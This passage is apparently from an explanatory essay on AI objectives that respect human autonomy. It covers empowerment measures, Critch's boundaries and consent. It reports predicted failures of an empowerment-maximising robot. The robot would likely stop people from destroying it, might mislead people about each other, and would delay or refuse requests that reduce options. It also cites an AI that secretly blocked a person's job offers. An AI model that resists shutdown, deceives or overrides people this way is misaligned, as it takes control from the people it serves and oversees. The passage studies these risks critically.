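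Yang and colleagues found in grid worlds that helping a user could disempower a bystander. The assistant's objective mattered most when the assistant could move boxes and freeze the bystander for three steps. In that setting, an assistant that inferred the user's goal left the bystander with less control than a randomly moving assistant did in 96% of worlds, compared with 27% for an assistant that increased the user's empowerment. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowering one expected him to move unpredictably. Some assistants also did harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed him because doing so would not help the user.

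Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that increased the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant that empowered only the user had reduced the bystander's control. The new assistant gave the bystander more control in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user got significantly less reward. The researchers gave both people equal weight and noted that the measure does not determine the right weights.

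### Power to reach many goals

The standard measure of empowerment assumes that people never make mistakes. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an alternative that accounts for them and tests it in a small simulated world where a locked door blocks a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go.

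Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, developed the measure further. For each goal g that a person might have, the robot estimates C(g), the probability that she would reach it if she tried, reduced slightly for any delay. With the setting they prefer, her power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

If Ann can reach any of four rooms with certainty, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as before. Squaring the probabilities makes unreliable options count for less. Suppose she can only choose between two coin tosses, each of which sends her to one of a different pair of rooms. She can then reach any of the four rooms with probability ½, so her power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

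This robot needs a set of goals that people might have, but not information about which ones Ann actually has. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive this set from what language models have learned about human goals, without data about individuals' goals. The robot also needs a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal, including their mistakes, the social norms they follow and what they expect others to do. It might therefore have much less information about Ann than a value learner would.

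The robot would also not offer Ann as many options as possible. If people are noisily rational, the number of options that maximises their power is about e^β − 1. If β is 2, that is about six options, and Ann picks the one she wants about 60% of the time. But if the robot overestimates β as 3, it will offer her 19 options, and that rate will fall to about 29%. The robot therefore still depends on a model of her mistakes, though not one that identifies her values.

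The robot asks for confirmation because of the same concern about mistakes. If people give the wrong command 10% of the time and delays do little harm, the probability that Ann gets what she wants, discounted for delay, is about 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately and 0.96 if it asks her to confirm once. Asking her a second time would slightly lower this probability.

Some of the robot's other likely behaviour conflicts with autonomy. Heitzig and Potham expect it to give someone the means to harm herself only if she is very unlikely to use them, which would often deny her what Feinberg called the right to err. It might mislead people about each other if this helped them reach their goals. It would usually let people pause it, unless it thought they relied on it too much. But since destroying it would permanently end its help, it would probably stop people from doing so, and Ann would not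 have the final say over whether to keep the robot.

The robot also has to combine the power of different people. Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives extra weight to those with the least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone affected, and a higher ξ protects the least powerful more. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, leaving her with 0 bits, no gain for the other can make up for it. But if three people have 1 bit each, taking away one person's last choice raises P if the other two each end up with more than 2 bits. A higher ξ prevents this trade but still allows similar ones when enough other people benefit. The formula protects people strongly, but it does not give anyone a right that others' gains can never outweigh.

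### People who want fewer options

People do not always want more power. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an AI assistant to stop them from having children for that reason.

People sometimes want fewer options, like the unwilling addict who asks his friends to hide his drugs. Suppose Ann asks a robot to lock two of her four rooms to keep her away from the cigarettes in one and the games console in the other. This would reduce her power from 2 bits to 1, so a robot that considered only how much power she would have after the doors were locked would refuse.

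Heitzig and Potham's robot has a reason to agree. Having the doors locked is one of the goals Ann might have, so always refusing would also reduce her power. If locking them is irreversible, the robot will tend to delay to give her longer to change her mind, but Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually. However, it treats her wish to lock the doors as only one of many goals she could have had. It has not learned that she has struggled with smoking for years and would never forgive a robot that left the cigarettes within reach.

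The adviser's client, who dislikes making decisions, keeps most of his power if he can dismiss his adviser and take back his decisions at any time, so the robot has little reason to object to the arrangement. But if the robot offers him choices, it sets the number of options by how well he chooses, not by how much he dislikes choosing. If he chooses carefully, with a β of 3, he will get 19 options, while a more careless person with a β of 2 will get six.

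To give someone fewer options, the robot would have to find out that he doesn't want them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could start without any beliefs about people's goals and gradually form some, while Du and colleagues propose combining empowerment with goal inference. Both suggestions are sensible, but they require the robot to learn something about what each person wants.

### Boundaries without preferences

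An AI could also respect people by staying out of areas that belong to them. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) called boundaries a key concept missing from utility theory. He meant layers that separate a living system from its surroundings, physically or mentally. His examples include cell membranes, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, network firewalls and national borders. The location of such a boundary does not depend entirely on what the system inside it thinks.

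Critch's argument concerns bargaining. To predict or recommend an agreement, economists usually need a disagreement point, meaning what each person gets if there is no deal. Suppose Ann and Ben can share £100 if they agree how to divide it, and each cares only about the money. One standard solution, proposed by John Nash, maximises the product of their gains:

(a − d₁) × (b − d₂)

Here a and b are what Ann and Ben receive, and d₁ and d₂ are what they would have without an agreement. If both would go home with nothing, they get £50 each. But if Ben can threaten to destroy £20 of Ann's property when the talks fail, d₁ becomes −20, and the solution gives Ann £40 and Ben £60.

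Utility functions do not determine the disagreement point, because they have no natural zero. Critch suggested that boundaries could supply it. If walls or a social convention keep Ben from attacking Ann's home, she can walk away and lose nothing. When neither protection exists, he suggested asking whether the two would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew what position they would be in. Boundaries might also help with AI objectives that compare an outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, since they could partly define "doing nothing".

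Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that biologists and neuroscientists had long written about the importance of boundaries. Critch agreed but said their ideas had not adequately reached economics and game theory.

We can define a boundary by the information that flows across it, without knowing anyone's preferences. A later part of Critch's series does this with Markov blankets, sets of variables that carry all the influence between a system and its surroundings. Suppose Ann's neighbour is equally likely to play music or not. What Ann can hear through her wall carries 0 bits of information about the neighbour's choice if the wall is soundproof, and 1 bit if it is so thin that she can always tell. If a listener in her flat would guess wrong one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits. Anyone could measure these amounts without knowing whether Ann likes the music.

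An AI that respected people's boundaries would need to know where they are, and would stay outside them or ask before crossing. It would still have to decide how much crossing to allow, since light, air and conversation cross people's boundaries all the time. It would also need to know local customs about things like personal space.

Some violations of autonomy do not cross any obvious boundary. The AI that secretly stopped other job offers from reaching Maria never entered her home or touched her. An empowering assistant would count the lost offers as a loss, but a rule against entering her space would not prohibit blocking them. Manipulation is harder to identify because people also learn by letting others' words affect them. The uncle who instilled his ambitions in his niece did so partly by talking to her. To object to what he did, the AI would have to tell manipulation from ordinary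 influence, which it cannot do by counting bits.

Measuring information flow also fails to capture Ann's complaint that the company worked out her values from her public posts. A model built only from those posts cannot contain more information about her mind than the posts do. By this measure, all of that information crossed the boundary when she published the posts, and the inference she objects to adds no further flow.

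### Permission to cross

People constantly want others to cross their boundaries. Critch gives the example of Alex, who would like to hug his boss in a culture where people do not touch each other without consent. Alex can know that a hug would cross a boundary, and that he should ask first, without knowing his boss's values. But if she says "fine" and takes a step back, he has to work out whether she really wants the hug.

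The same problem arises with more serious boundary crossings. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut in a person's skin. The difference is whether she agreed to it and knew what she was agreeing to, which no description of her skin can show. Before crossing a boundary, an AI must therefore find out what she wants and understands, just as the consent-seeking robot must.

A boundary reduces how much the AI has to learn. Ann's neighbour can leave her flat alone without knowing anything about her, and if he wants to come in, he only needs to ask whether he may. An AI could follow the same rule, as long as it treated silence or an unclear answer as a "no". It would sometimes stay outside when she would have welcomed it, and it could not use this rule to make decisions about the air she shares with her neighbour.
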